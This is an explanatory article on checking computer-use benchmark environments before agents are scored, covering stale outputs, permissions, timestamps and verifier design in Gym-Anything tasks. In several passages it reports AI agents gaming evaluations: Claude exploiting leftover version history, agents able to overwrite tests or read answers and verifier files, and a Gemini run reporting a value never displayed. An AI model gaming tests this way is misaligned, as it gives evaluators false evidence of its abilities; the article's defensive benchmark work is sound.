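# Checking a computer-use benchmark environment before an agent is scored: software state, permissions, stale outputs and network access

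## How a benchmark run produces a score, and how the environment can spoil it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software much as a person does, by reading the screen and sending mouse clicks, keystrokes or typed commands. Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed it. The agent works on each task inside an environment, which consists of an operating system and its applications, files, accounts and services. A separate program, called the harness, starts the environment, runs the agent and collects the score.

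The score usually depends on what the agent leaves behind, whatever the agent itself reports. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight. The guide defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. This rule is sensible, but it makes the score depend on a database the agent did not create, on a machine whose history the agent does not know. If the booking service was down, or if a reservation from yesterday's test is still there, the score mostly reflects the environment rather than the agent.

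Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, a framework for turning ordinary software into test environments, write a task as a triple:

T = (E_s₀, p, V)

Here E_s₀ is the environment in its intended start state s₀, p is the instruction, and V is the verifier, a function that turns the record of the agent's run into a score. Whoever writes p and V assumes that the machine is in state s₀. The definition includes no test of that assumption, so V returns a score even if the agent starts in some other state.

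### One run, from a clean machine to a verdict

One Gym-Anything task asks the agent to enrol a student, Jane Doe, in a course called Intro to Biology on Moodle, an open-source web platform that schools and universities use to run courses. The framework's documentation page *Tasks and Checks* describes the files in the task's folder. `task.json` holds the instruction, the run limits (300 seconds and 40 steps in the simplified version shown there) and the names of the scripts to run. The setup script, `setup_task.sh`, puts the environment into the task's start state. The export script, `export_result.sh`, saves the results once the agent has stopped, and `verifier.py` decides whether the agent succeeded.

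At the start of a run, the harness either starts a fresh machine or restores a snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier state. According to Gym Anything's *Benchmarks*, all the Moodle tasks share one environment folder, whose scripts then install and configure Moodle before any task begins. Repeating this for every run would be slow, so the framework can save checkpoints after installation, after configuration and after task setup, and later runs skip the stages already done. Some checkpoints hold only the disk, so restoring one means rebooting the machine, which Aggarwal and colleagues say takes two to five minutes, and restarting every service. The desktop may then appear before Moodle's web server is ready. Other checkpoints also hold the memory and the running processes, and these restore in about three seconds with their windows still open. If one was saved with an error message on the screen,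 that message will reappear in every run that uses it.

The setup script then resets the Moodle database, creates the records for the student and the course, restarts the Moodle service and leaves the application ready. The agent receives its instruction only after these steps. Gym Anything's *Evaluation* describes the loop that follows, in which the harness captures an observation (typically a screenshot), the agent responds with actions, and the harness carries them out and returns the results. When the loop ends, the harness sends a finishing signal, which starts the export script and then the verifier. For the enrolment task, the verifier queries the Moodle database to check whether the right student is enrolled in the right course.

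A stage can go wrong while the later stages still run normally. This table gives one invented example of a fault for each stage.

| Stage | A fault that could arise | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the machine | The harness reuses the last run's machine, whose disk is full, and Moodle cannot save the enrolment | False fail |
| Install or load the software | A blocked download leaves Moodle without a component that the enrolment page needs | False fail |
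| Run `setup_task.sh` | The database reset fails, and Jane Doe is still enrolled from the run before | False pass |
| Give the instruction from `task.json` | Moodle is still restarting, and the agent spends its 40 steps on an error page | False fail |
| Let the agent act | The agent's Moodle account has no right to enrol students | False fail |
| Run `export_result.sh` | The script crashes, and a verifier that relies on its file reads an earlier run's successful result | False pass |
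| Run `verifier.py` | The query accepts Jane Doe in any course, and the agent put her in the wrong one | False pass |

A false fail is a failure that the harness records even though the agent did the task, or because the environment made the task impossible. A false pass is a success that the harness records even though the agent did not do the task. A run is invalid if its environment was faulty, because its result is then not reliable evidence about the agent.

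An invalid run can still end in the right verdict. If Jane Doe is already enrolled, a competent agent that opens the right page and goes through the right steps deserves its pass, but an agent that did nothing would also pass. A wrong verdict can also come from a valid run, since the careless query in the table's last row would produce a false pass even on a correctly prepared machine. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of older Windows applications, uses the similar-sounding term "invalid success" for cases where an agent reports success but returns, for example, the wrong patient identifier. That is the agent's mistake and can happen without any fault in the environment.

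Running each task several times, the usual remedy for noisy scores, works poorly when the environment causes the failures. Anthropic points out that runs that fail because of the same limitation, such as too little memory, are not independent. Ten runs on a machine with a full disk are therefore closer to one observation than to ten.

Leftovers from earlier runs can raise or lower a score. Anthropic's engineers saw their model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by previous trials. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the opposite effect on coding agents. They had one agent attempt tasks and kept the attempts that it submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. Other agents then received the same requests, with the code repository or the machine as the first agent had left it. Across five models, success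 was 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from clean starts on tasks from one source benchmark, and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on tasks from another. On the first benchmark, most of the failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the beginning. The requests and tests were the same in both conditions, so the drop came from the start state. Li and colleagues chose leftovers that looked finished but were not, so a stray file would probably do less damage.

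### Two conditions for a sound score

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, offer a way to sort these faults. After studying 17 widely used benchmarks and the problems that others had reported in them, they drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity requires that the verdict is positive if and only if the agent did the task. Together they form a chain:

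capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive verdict

Each double arrow can fail in two ways. Task validity fails if Moodle is down, because even an agent that knows how to enrol students cannot do so. It also fails if Jane Doe is already enrolled, because an agent that knows nothing about Moodle still ends up in the desired state. Zhu and colleagues call the first problem an impossible task and the second a shortcut. Outcome validity fails when the agent enrols Jane Doe but the verifier cannot connect to the database and scores the run as zero. It also fails when she is not enrolled but the verifier reads an old file that lists her as enrolled.

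Most environment faults therefore fall under task validity, because they change what the agent has to do or is able to do. Stale outputs, which are result files or records that existed before the agent began, can fall under either condition. If an old enrolment is still in the database, the verifier correctly reports that Jane Doe is on the course, but her enrolment no longer indicates any skill on the agent's part. If an old result file remains, the verifier misreports the state of the course. A better verifier query would fix neither case, since the first needs a working database reset and the second needs the old file deleted.

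Zhu and colleagues treat clearing old data as part of task validity. In their example, KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, and an agent's program could fetch them by reading beyond its allotted area. They also ask benchmark builders to isolate agents from the answers and the tests. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes. The sample configuration in Gym Anything's *Spec Reference* makes the Moodle task folder visible inside the environment but read-only. The read-only setting should stop an agent from rewriting `verifier.py`, but it does not by itself stop the agent from reading the file.

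Whether a fault causes a false pass or a false fail also depends on what counts as success. A broken service normally causes a false fail. But τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service work, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passes them. A broken booking service would also produce a false pass on these tasks, because no agent could change the database.

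"If and only if" is an ideal, and it seems best to read it as a claim about tasks, not single runs. Agents vary between attempts, so a capable agent will sometimes fail in a flawless environment, and one failed enrolment does not show that the task is invalid. A task that no agent ever passes is more suspicious, and Anthropic's guide advises suspecting the task first when a leading model fails all of many attempts.

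### Three moments for a check

Some checks happen once, when someone builds the task. The most direct is a reference solution, a known way of doing the task that the verifier ought to accept. If a script can enrol Jane Doe and `verifier.py` then reports a pass, the task is possible and the verifier recognises success. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) combines reference solutions with negative controls, deliberately wrong attempts that should not pass. It also searched for loopholes, ran a pilot with a model that was not being evaluated and then froze the tasks. Its reference solutions use only the tools that an agent can call. This restriction matters for computer-use tasks because setup scripts often run as the administrator and can write to folders that are closed to the agent account, the operating-system user under which the agent acts. A reference solution run as the administrator could therefore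 pass even if the agent lacked the permissions to do the task.

Gym-Anything uses AI models for much of this work. One agent builds the environment and collects evidence that it works, and a second agent audits that evidence against an eleven-item checklist. For tasks that a cheaper model generated in bulk, the framework launches each one, takes a screenshot and uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to check whether the screen matches the task description. It discards tasks that do not match. This should catch a Moodle page that never loaded, but an unwanted enrolment in the database will usually not show on the first screen. Aggarwal and colleagues state that they did not solve every task from start to finish and cannot guarantee that all are solvable.

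A task that worked when it was built can still fail later because a website has changed, a service starts slowly, or the previous run left something behind. Pre-run checks test the environment for such problems after setup and before the agent's first action. *SentinelBench* (2026), whose agents watch web pages for events over long periods, builds the check into its start-up sequence. The harness gives the agent its task only after the server has confirmed that it is ready. The simulated events begin only when the agent opens the starting page, so a slow browser does not make the agent miss any.

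Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, run their tasks on business software in isolated environments so that one task does not interfere with another. A harness could test whether such isolation has worked, and prevent some false passes, by running the verifier once before the agent does anything. For the enrolment task, a pass at that point would mean that Jane Doe is already on the course. A result of "not enrolled" would not show that the environment is ready, because the verifier would also return it if the course did not exist or the enrolment page were broken. The harness therefore also needs to check that the course record exists, the page loads and the account has the right to enrol. This second check can itself disturb the start state, since a trial enrolment that nobody removes becomes a stale record.

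A pre-run check cannot catch later failures, such as a service that crashes at the agent's twentieth step, so someone has to inspect the run afterwards. Gym Anything's *First Run* suggests confirming that the reset completed cleanly, that the harness saved screenshots and a summary file, and that the verifier's output looks reasonable. These checks show that the reset, harness and verifier ran, but not that the start state was correct. *LegacyWorld* goes further for its patient-record tasks by comparing the database before and after the run and accepting only the intended changes. On the Moodle task, this method would expose an old enrolment because nothing would have changed. It works only if the harness saves the database's state before the run.

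The final state alone often doesn't show why a run failed. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), where agents work with calendars, notes, reminders and email, the most common failure was a missing, incomplete or misdirected entry, which the paper attributes to the agents. But a calendar that silently rejected entries would also leave them missing. Distinguishing an agent's error from a faulty application requires a record of the run, including screenshots, the agent's actions and the logs of the setup scripts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses such records to separate verifier errors from broken tasks among recorded failures. The AI judges in that audit detected fewer verifier errors without screenshots.

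## The eleven checks of Gym-Anything, applied to an Android Studio task

Gym-Anything, the framework behind the Moodle task, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Aggarwal and colleagues released it in April 2026 and presented it that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used it to build environments for 200 applications on Linux, Windows and Android, including office programs, medical-imaging tools and earthquake monitors. Building that many by hand would take too long, so one AI agent builds each environment and a second audits it. The paper lists eleven checks for the audit and applies them to a programming task in Android Studio.

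### The build-and-audit loop

The agent that builds the environment, which the paper calls the creation agent, works from a prompt of about 800 lines. It studies the framework, researches the application, writes the setup scripts and starts the machine. It then tests the result by repeatedly taking a screenshot, working out what it shows and acting on it. The last phase includes a clean start without any saved snapshot. This matters because the creation agent may have repaired something by hand during testing. The repair would survive in a snapshot, but a fresh machine has only the changes the scripts make.

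According to Gym Anything's documentation page for this loop, *creation_audit*, the creation agent is next reminded to recheck its prompt, because agents tend to drop instructions over a long session. Two rounds of audit follow by default. In each round, a new audit agent that has not seen the creation agent's reasoning reviews the evidence folder, `evidence_docs`, and writes a report. The creation agent then fixes the reported problems. The whole process takes from 30 minutes to several hours per application.

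The audit agent has the same tools and files as the creation agent and differs only in its prompt, which instructs it to treat the creation agent as an adversary, ignore all comments in the code and prefer screenshots to written claims. On ten applications, Aggarwal and colleagues compared audits by the model that had built the environment with audits by a different model. Both found the same critical faults, but the different model found an average of 2.1 additional problems per environment, most of low or moderate severity. The comparison had no independent list of faults, so it cannot show how many problems both auditors missed.

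Creation agents also keep shared notes on what failed and what fixed it. One agent found that a web platform with several services needed a script that kept checking the services until they were ready and only then opened the application's window. Later agents adopted this as the default for web applications. It directly fixes the Moodle fault in which the desktop appears before the web server is up.

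### The checklist

The audit agent judges each environment against the eleven items below, and Aggarwal and colleagues accept an environment only if it passes all of them. The last column, which gives the wrong score that each check can prevent, is not part of their list. JSON, mentioned in item 8, is a text format for structured data, and `/tmp/` is the Linux folder for temporary files.

| # | Check | What must hold | Wrong score it can prevent |
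|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software running | The application is visible and in its correct start state | False fail: the agent uses up its steps starting or repairing the application |
| 2 | Data files valid | All project and data files exist and are larger than zero bytes | False fail: the agent needs a file that is missing or empty |
| 3 | Permissions correct | The agent account can write to the output folders | False fail: the agent finishes the work but cannot save it |
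| 4 | Stale outputs cleared | No result files remain from earlier runs | False pass: the verifier reads an earlier run's success |
| 5 | Timestamp recorded | `/tmp/task_start_timestamp` exists | False pass: the verifier cannot tell an old file from a new one |
| 6 | Data elements present | Everything the task presupposes (bugs, records, assets) is in place | False fail if a needed record is missing; false pass if a bug is already repaired |
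| 7 | Operations possible | The core tools run, so that a build starts or a query executes | False fail: no agent could do the task |
| 8 | Export script works | `export_result.sh` produces valid JSON | False fail if the verifier finds no readable result; false pass if it finds an old one |
| 9 | File writing | The agent account can write to the project files and to `/tmp/` | False fail: the system refuses the agent's edits |
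| 10 | Network access | The machine can make outbound connections, if the task needs them | False fail: a download that the task depends on never arrives |
| 11 | GUI accessible | The window manager reports an active application window | False fail: the agent has no window to work in |

Seven of the eleven items guard only against false fails, which is understandable because the framework's main difficulty is getting unfamiliar software to run. But no item checks whether the agent could pass falsely by finding the expected answer on the machine, for instance by reading `verifier.py` in a visible task folder like Moodle's.

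### The evidence behind each item

The creation agent has to supply screenshots, structured data and the output of the export script. The screenshots must show the application running after the machine has started, the correct start state of each task, and no blocking error dialogs. The structured data includes one JSON file per task with the results of database queries, file checks and service checks. It also includes baseline counts, such as the number of customer records before the agent adds one. The export output must show that `export_result.sh` finishes without an error and that its JSON contains all the expected fields.

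A screenshot can show a dialog blocking the application, which a database query would miss. A query can find an unwanted record, such as Jane Doe's old enrolment. A trial run of the export script is useful because if the script crashes at the end of a real run, the agent's work may be impossible to score.

### An app with nine planted bugs

Android Studio is the standard program for writing Android apps, and here it runs on a Linux desktop. The task, `complete_offline_caching_feature`, concerns a study-planning app called StudyPlanner. In the task's scenario, the developers have half finished a feature that keeps a copy of the app's data on the phone so that the app also works offline. The feature contains nine deliberate bugs in seven files. The agent must fix them all and then run `./gradlew assembleDebug`, which uses the build tool Gradle to turn the source code into an installable app.

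| File | Planted bug | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| `app/build.gradle.kts` | The file uses a code generator, KSP, without declaring its plugin | Compile |
| `app/build.gradle.kts` | A library for converting JSON is missing | Compile |
| `Converters.kt` | No function turns a stored timestamp back into a date | Compile |
| `OfflineCacheRepository` | The code calls a server function by a name that does not exist | Compile |
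| `SessionLogViewModel` | The code assigns one type of data stream to a property of another type | Compile |
| `SubjectListViewModel` | The screen uses a temporary in-memory store instead of the offline cache | Logic |
| `Migrations.kt` | A database upgrade adds only one of two new columns | Logic |
| `FlashCardDto.kt` | The code swaps the question and the answer on a flash card | Logic |
| `OfflineCacheRepository` | The test for outdated data compares milliseconds with seconds | Logic |

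A compile bug stops Gradle from building the app. A logic bug lets the build succeed, but the finished app misbehaves.

The evidence log for this task dates from 20 March 2026. Its first screenshot shows Android Studio with the project loaded and a "What's New" panel open. A later one shows the project's files, the build file and an error message, and a final one shows the application still in that state. The log also lists at least 46 data files, none of them empty.

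A single text file in the log covers stale outputs and the start time. It shows that the result file, `/tmp/task_result.json`, does not exist, because `setup_task.sh` has removed any earlier copy. It also shows that `/tmp/task_start_timestamp` contains 1774035931, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 19:45:31 UTC on 20 March 2026. This matches the test date, which is a small piece of evidence that the setup script wrote the file during the test and that it was not left over from an older machine.

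According to the same text file, the setup script saved a screenshot and the MD5 hashes of the seven buggy files. An MD5 hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. After the run, an export script can compute the hashes again to find which files the agent changed. A changed hash shows that the agent edited a file, but not that the edit was correct. The agent could also fix a bug without changing the buggy file's hash, for example by supplying the missing date function in another file and leaving `Converters.kt` alone. A verifier that required all seven hashes to change might then produce a false fail.

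The log also contains a write test run as `ga`, the agent's account, rather than as the administrator. A ping, which sends a short message to another machine and waits for a reply, succeeds. The task may well need the network, because Gradle has to fetch the KSP plugin and the JSON library once the agent declares them, unless copies are already on the machine. The ping does not show that these downloads would work. The window check uses `wmctrl`, a Linux command that lists open windows. Finally, `export_result.sh` runs and produces valid JSON.

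### Why "operations possible" passes on a broken build

Item 7 requires the tools to run. The log marks it as passed, with a file called `05_build_failure.txt` as evidence. Gradle starts, reads the project and stops with an error, as it should, because the project contains five compile bugs for the agent to fix. If the build succeeded at this point, the environment would be faulty, perhaps because the setup script had copied in a repaired version, and the agent could get credit for bugs it never had to fix.

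A Gradle build can also fail because Java is missing, the Android development kit is in the wrong place or the disk is full, so a check that looks only at whether the build succeeded cannot distinguish a properly prepared task from a broken machine. The log contains the message "Unresolved reference: ksp", which matches the first planted bug, so the build failed for an intended reason. Checks for other repair tasks also have to look for the specific intended failure, whether the fault is in a database, a spreadsheet or a network configuration.

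Still, this failed build is limited evidence. Gradle processes `build.gradle.kts` before it compiles any of the app's code, so an unknown name in that file stops the build before the four remaining compile bugs can appear. The failure also doesn't show that the rest of the tool chain would work after the agent had repaired the build file. If the machine lacked the memory to compile the whole app, for example, the start state would look the same, and every agent would fail later for a reason outside its control.

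Other evidence fills some of these gaps. The log contains files on the Java and Android configuration, and a separate set of files confirms that all nine bugs are present. Inspecting this second set is essential for the four logic bugs, which don't affect the build. If the setup script had left out the swapped flash cards, the build would still have failed with the same KSP message, and the omission would have been visible only in `FlashCardDto.kt`.

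A reference solution would be a stronger test. Someone could apply the nine repairs to a copy of the project, confirm that it builds, and then discard the copy. Aggarwal and colleagues do not require a completed run. Their prompt for the audit agent accepts evidence that a task is feasible, such as a proper start state and a reasonable configuration. Skipping the run is defensible for 200 applications, but the Android Studio task depends on a long chain of tools, and a successful build after the repairs would have settled most of the doubts about item 7.

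### Where the checklist is thin

The paper lists eleven checks, but the table of results for Android Studio has twelve rows because it splits the export check in two. The list has a single item, "Export script works", while the table has one row for "Export/save works" and another for valid JSON from `export_result.sh`. Both rows cite a trial of the export script, though in different evidence files, so the extra row adds little.

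The twelve rows of the Android Studio table probably come from the procedure for CUA-World-Long, a set of 200 especially long tasks, one per application, that Aggarwal and colleagues made in addition to their main collection. That procedure includes a live test with twelve checkpoints, and the table's rows follow them in the same order. The twelve-point version lists "export operations work" separately from the check on `export_result.sh`. The first probably refers to exporting or saving from within the application. A drawing program's export menu, for example, can be broken even if the script that collects the results works. The eleven-item list doesn't make this distinction.

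The eleven-item list also has a weaker last check than the live test. The live test requires that the agent can reach every interface element the task mentions, while the list requires only that the window manager reports an active window. `wmctrl` can confirm that Android Studio has a window open, but not that the Build menu responds or that no dialog is covering it. The screenshots partly compensate for this.

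Several other items establish less than their names suggest:

- "Data files valid" requires files that exist and are not empty. A download that saved a web server's error page under the name of the dataset would satisfy it.
- "Timestamp recorded" requires the file to exist, so a timestamp from the wrong day would also pass.
- "Export script works" requires valid JSON, and a file can be valid JSON even if every value in it is wrong. The trial also takes place before anyone has solved the task. A script that handles a failed build correctly but crashes on a successful one would pass the check and then spoil the result of a capable agent.

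In the Android Studio log, the evidence for "Stale outputs cleared" covers only one path, `/tmp/task_result.json`. A compiled copy of the app left over from an earlier successful build might be more dangerous. If the verifier checked for a finished app and the old one was still in the project's output folder, an agent that had fixed nothing could pass. The setup script may well start from a clean copy of the project, but the absence of the result file does not show that it does.

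Item 9 requires that the agent account can write to `/tmp/`, which many programs need. But the setup script also puts the start timestamp and the original hashes in `/tmp/`, and the export script's result is expected there. The agent might be able to alter these records, depending on which user owns each file, and the checklist does not cover ownership.

The time limit is not on the list either. The Android Studio task allows 300 steps and 1,800 seconds, an average of six seconds per step, including Gradle builds. If the harness enforces both limits, a slow model could run out of time with most of its steps unused. The score would then depend on speed as well as the ability to repair the app, which some benchmark designers might want.

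### What the audit agent actually does

The paper gives two accounts of the audit. In the main text, the audit agent studies the screenshots and logs, inspects the scripts and, if necessary, runs the environment. In the checklist appendix, it reviews the evidence without re-running anything. Gym-Anything is closer to the appendix, since it describes an agent that reads the evidence folder and writes a report. A published audit of SeisComP, the earthquake-monitoring software, also fits the appendix's account. The agent reported that it could not confirm that the environment worked because the evidence folder was empty, but if it routinely started environments, it could have checked this directly.

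Audit agents could probably start an environment but usually relied on the files. If so, their verdicts depend on evidence that the creation agent selected from one start of the machine. The PASS entries for Android Studio are in the evidence log itself, so they probably came from the system that prepared the task rather than from an independent auditor. The raw files behind the entries make them more credible than a bare claim, because a reader can compare the timestamp with the date or match the error message to the planted bug.

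It is also unclear which checklist the audit agents used. A second appendix reproduces five criteria from their prompt, covering the wording of the task, its start state, the authenticity of the data, the instruction to distrust comments, and the checking of the evidence. The sample audits follow these five criteria, which are better than the eleven items at catching a badly written task, such as one whose instruction gives away the answer, but do not mention stale files, timestamps, permissions or the network. The audit agents may have received the eleven items through another instruction. The Android Studio example shows that the creation side carried out the eleven checks, but from the published evidence it is less certain that an auditor went through them one by one.

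The rule that every item must pass is also stricter than the documented procedure. The Gym-Anything command runs a fixed number of audit rounds, two by default, and the documentation describes no final test that an environment must pass. As described, the creation agent responds to each audit report, so any repairs it makes after the last round would not be audited. The documented advice is to validate the configuration files afterwards, start the environment and watch the desktop. For the published benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 200 environments launch correctly and that every task in CUA-World-Long loads with the right start state and data.

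The rest of the collection was checked less thoroughly. After an environment is complete, an agent writes five demanding tasks for it, and a cheaper model uses these as patterns for 75 more. According to Gym-Anything's *propose_and_amplify*, the cheaper model also writes each new task's setup script, export script and verifier. Items 4, 5 and 8 depend on these files, but the model writes them without running the software, and only the screenshot filter checks the result. In a trial on ten applications, 88.9% of the tasks based on such patterns had a start screen that matched the instruction, compared with 55.2% of tasks written without them. After filtering, 12,103 tasks remained across the 200 applications. These tasks may not have passed all eleven checks, because a start screen cannot show whether the output folder is writable or the export script works. Gym-Anything leaves users to run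 new tasks live and test their setup and verifiers.

### Which checks happen again before a scored run

Neither the paper nor the documentation describes repeating the eleven checks before each scored run. The sequence in the Gym-Anything documentation has no checking step between the setup script and the instruction. The task file fields it lists include a setup script, an export script and a time limit on the setup, but no pre-run check. The list covers only the common fields, so an undocumented check remains possible.

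Gym Anything's *CLI Reference* describes `benchmark` as the main way to evaluate agents. The command's options cover the agent, the model, the number of steps, parallel runs and the verifier, but none of them tests the start state. `doctor` checks the computer that hosts the environments, for example for the required virtualisation software. `validate` and `verify spec` check the configuration files, which can be correct even when Android Studio is stuck on an error screen.

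The setup script is the part that runs again at every full setup. For tasks like the Android Studio one, it fetches the data, deletes old outputs, records the start time and launches the application. It therefore repeats the deletion and timestamp steps relevant to items 4 and 5, but no documented step then confirms that the deletion succeeded. The closest thing to a repeated check is the waiting routine that creation agents adopted for web applications, which holds back the application's window until the services respond. This routine covers only part of item 1, and only for some of the software.

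The setup script may not run if the harness restores a snapshot taken after task setup. Gym Anything's *Runners* shows that Docker, QEMU and the Android emulator support saved states, while the other ways of starting an environment do not. Only QEMU can also restore the memory and running programs. A snapshot lets every agent start from the same files, including any that the original audit examined. But if someone had saved the Android Studio task on 20 March and restored it in April, `/tmp/task_start_timestamp` would still contain 1774035931. Item 5 would pass because the file exists, even though its value would no longer be the start time of the run.

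An evaluator who wants more assurance can run `verify task`, which resets a task, ends it immediately and runs the final check without an agent. The Android Studio task should fail this check because all nine bugs are still there. A pass would point to a leftover result or a careless verifier. But the expected failure would not show that the environment is ready, as with an early run of Moodle's verifier. The command also starts its own copy of the environment, so its result applies to the scored run only as far as both copies start in the same way.

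A check on permissions and tools fits naturally at the end of `setup_task.sh`. The script could try to write to the project as `ga`, start a build and look for the expected KSP error, then remove whatever the trial left behind. The documentation does not cover what the harness does if a setup script ends with an error, so an evaluator would have to find out whether the run stops or the agent starts anyway. The framework saves each setup script's output with the record of the run, so a failed check would at least be visible there afterwards.

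How much a missed check matters also depends on the verifier. Aggarwal and colleagues calculated their published scores with a vision-language model that compares screenshots of the run with a list of subtasks. They preferred it because it agreed with human judges on 93.3% of 60 sampled runs, while verifier programs written by a model agreed on only 43.3%, mainly because the programs could not read the agents' output files properly. A stale `/tmp/task_result.json` is unlikely to affect a score based on screenshots, but it could easily cause a wrong score from a program like `verifier.py`, which Gym-Anything describes as the usual kind of check for its tasks. Blocked downloads and unwritable folders are a problem under either method because they prevent the agent from doing the work.

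## A flight-report task: leftover files, start times and export scripts

A stale file does the most damage when the whole result of a task is one short file. In one such task from Gym-Anything's collection, the agent must use Aerobridge, open-source software for managing drone flights, to find how many minutes an operator called SkyHigh Surveyors flew in October 2023. It must save the total in `/home/ga/Documents/utilization_report.txt`. Aggarwal and colleagues supply the verifier with the answer of 135 minutes, the sum of a 45-minute flight on 5 October and a 90-minute flight on 12 October. The verifier may accept anything from 133 to 137. The database also contains flights by other operators and in other months as distractors.

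The task is real, but the faults below are hypothetical. The published scores are based on screenshots, so these faults would matter most to an evaluator who instead verifies results with a program that reads the saved file.

### How an old "135" becomes a pass

Suppose that on Monday an agent solves the task and saves "135" to `utilization_report.txt` in the Documents folder. The harness keeps the machine running, and on Tuesday a second agent receives the same task on it. The setup script reloads the flight records but doesn't clear the Documents folder. The second agent stops without doing anything. The export script finds Monday's file and copies its contents into `/tmp/task_result.json`. The verifier reads 135, which is within the accepted range, and returns a pass.

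Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, a benchmark that covers desktop, phone and web tasks, write their scoring rule in a form that makes the problem easy to see:

R(τ) = g(s_T)

Here τ is the record of the run, s_T is the environment's final state, and g is the task's evaluator. The score depends only on the final state. If the agent does nothing, the final state is essentially the start state s₀, so the score is g(s₀). Monday's file makes g(s₀) a pass, and the formula does not depend on who wrote the file.

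When Gym-Anything runs several copies of a machine from one saved disk, each copy writes its changes to a separate file, so a new copy starts without the earlier copies' changes. The old report can still carry over if the harness reuses a machine, if someone saved the disk after a trial run, or if the Documents folder is a folder on the host computer that several runs share. The framework's configuration allows such shared folders, either read-only or writable. OS-Omni also has tasks in which an Ubuntu or Windows desktop displays an Android phone, and resetting only the desktop could leave an old file on the phone.

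Repeating the task makes the error worse. Suppose that an agent truly completes it with probability p, and that its failed runs leave the Documents folder untouched. After one success, every later run passes. The chance of a recorded pass in run i is then

1 − (1 − p)^i

For an agent with a true success rate of 20%, the expected pass rate is then 20% in the first run, 36% in the second and 49% in the third, and averages 64% over ten runs. The real inflation would probably be smaller, because an agent that fails often replaces the leftover with a wrong number. If several agents take turns on the same machine, their order also matters, since a weak agent benefits from following a strong one.

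Anthropic's guide, published in January 2026, advises starting each trial from a clean environment so that trials don't share leftover files, cached data or exhausted resources. For the Aerobridge task, a fresh copy of the whole machine would satisfy most of this advice, but the setup script should still delete any old report in case the copy contains one.

### Delete, confirm, record the time, compare

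A sound setup script for this task does three things in order, and the export script or verifier adds a fourth:

1. Delete the old report and the old `/tmp/task_result.json`.
2. Confirm that both files are gone, and stop the run if either remains.
3. Record the start timestamp, after every other change that the setup makes.
4. When the agent has finished, accept the report only if its modification time is later than the start timestamp.

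In a Linux shell script, steps 1 to 3 could look like this:

```
report=/home/ga/Documents/utilization_report.txt
result=/tmp/task_result.json
rm -f "$report" "$result"
if [ -e "$report" ] || [ -e "$result" ]; then exit 1; fi
date +%s > /tmp/task_start_timestamp
```

The `rm` line deletes the files and raises no error if they do not exist. The `if` line exits with an error if any file remains, which helps only if the harness then stops the run. The last line records the start time.

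The old report and the old JSON file both need deleting because either can cause a false pass. The export script can collect the old report, and the verifier can read the old JSON file if the export script crashes.

Step 2 confirms the deletion because deletion can fail unnoticed. The script may lack permission to remove the file, or someone may have changed the path in the instruction but not in the setup script. The confirmation would miss the second mistake, because it checks the same wrong path the script used. Taking the path from one shared setting avoids this. Another risk, particularly with snapshots that preserve open windows, is an editor that still has Monday's report open. Even with the file deleted, the text would still be on the screen, and the next agent would only have to save it.

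Deleting everything in the folder can ruin a task. In another task from the same collection, the agent must write a clinical monitoring report in Apache OpenOffice. The input, `visit_notes.json`, is in the same Documents folder as the required report, so a script that emptied the folder would remove the input and cause a false fail.

The full condition for a pass is then

file exists, and m > t₀, and 133 ≤ total ≤ 137

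where m is the report's modification time and t₀ is the start timestamp. The operating system normally updates a file's modification time whenever a program writes to the file. Tuesday's idle agent now fails twice over, because the setup script has deleted the file and because Monday's date would be too early even if the deletion had failed.

The time comparison catches old files, but an agent could still copy an old answer into a new one. If the deleted report is still in the desktop's rubbish bin, for example, the agent could read "135" there and save it in a new file. Claude gained this kind of advantage from the version history of earlier trials. A setup script could generate different flights for each run, so that an old total would usually be wrong. Evaluators would then have to give every agent the same series of databases to keep the comparison fair.

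Gym-Anything's screenshot verifier also runs a short list of integrity checks, including one for whether the agent exploited something in the environment to avoid the work. A run that fails any of them scores zero. Among about 3,000 runs by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the checks flagged 21 that had otherwise scored above 75, and human reviewers agreed with 15 of the flags. In one of these cases, the agent mistyped a number in a statistics program, which then displayed a probability of 0.9999998. The agent reported the correct value, 0.0307893, although the program had never shown it, so a verifier that checked only the final report could not have detected the problem.

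### When the time comparison gives the wrong answer

The shell command above stores whole seconds, as does the timestamp in the Android Studio log, but Linux usually stores modification times more precisely. If the setup script creates an empty template report at 31.2 seconds past the minute and records the start at 31.6, the start is stored as 31. The template then appears to be newer than the start and counts as the agent's work. Rounding both times down and accepting equal values would have the same result. The simplest remedy is to round both times down, require a strictly later value, and wait one second between recording the timestamp and starting the agent. Without the wait, the check could reject a real output from the first second of the run. A computer-use agent is unlikely to finish that quickly, but a scripted reference solution might.

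A file that appears in a folder during the run can have an old modification time. Moving a file normally leaves this time unchanged, and unpacking an archive usually restores the dates stored inside it. If a task asked the agent to unpack last year's flight logs, the correct files could all look older than the run, and the comparison would produce a false fail. This is less likely in the Aerobridge task because the agent has to write its own total. Linux also records when a file's metadata last changed, and unpacking an archive sets this time to the present for the extracted files. But a script that only changes a file's owner also updates it, which can make an old file look new.

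An ordinary copy, by contrast, usually gives old contents a new date. If a background program restored the Documents folder from a backup just after setup finished, the file containing Monday's "135" would have Tuesday's timestamp and pass the check.

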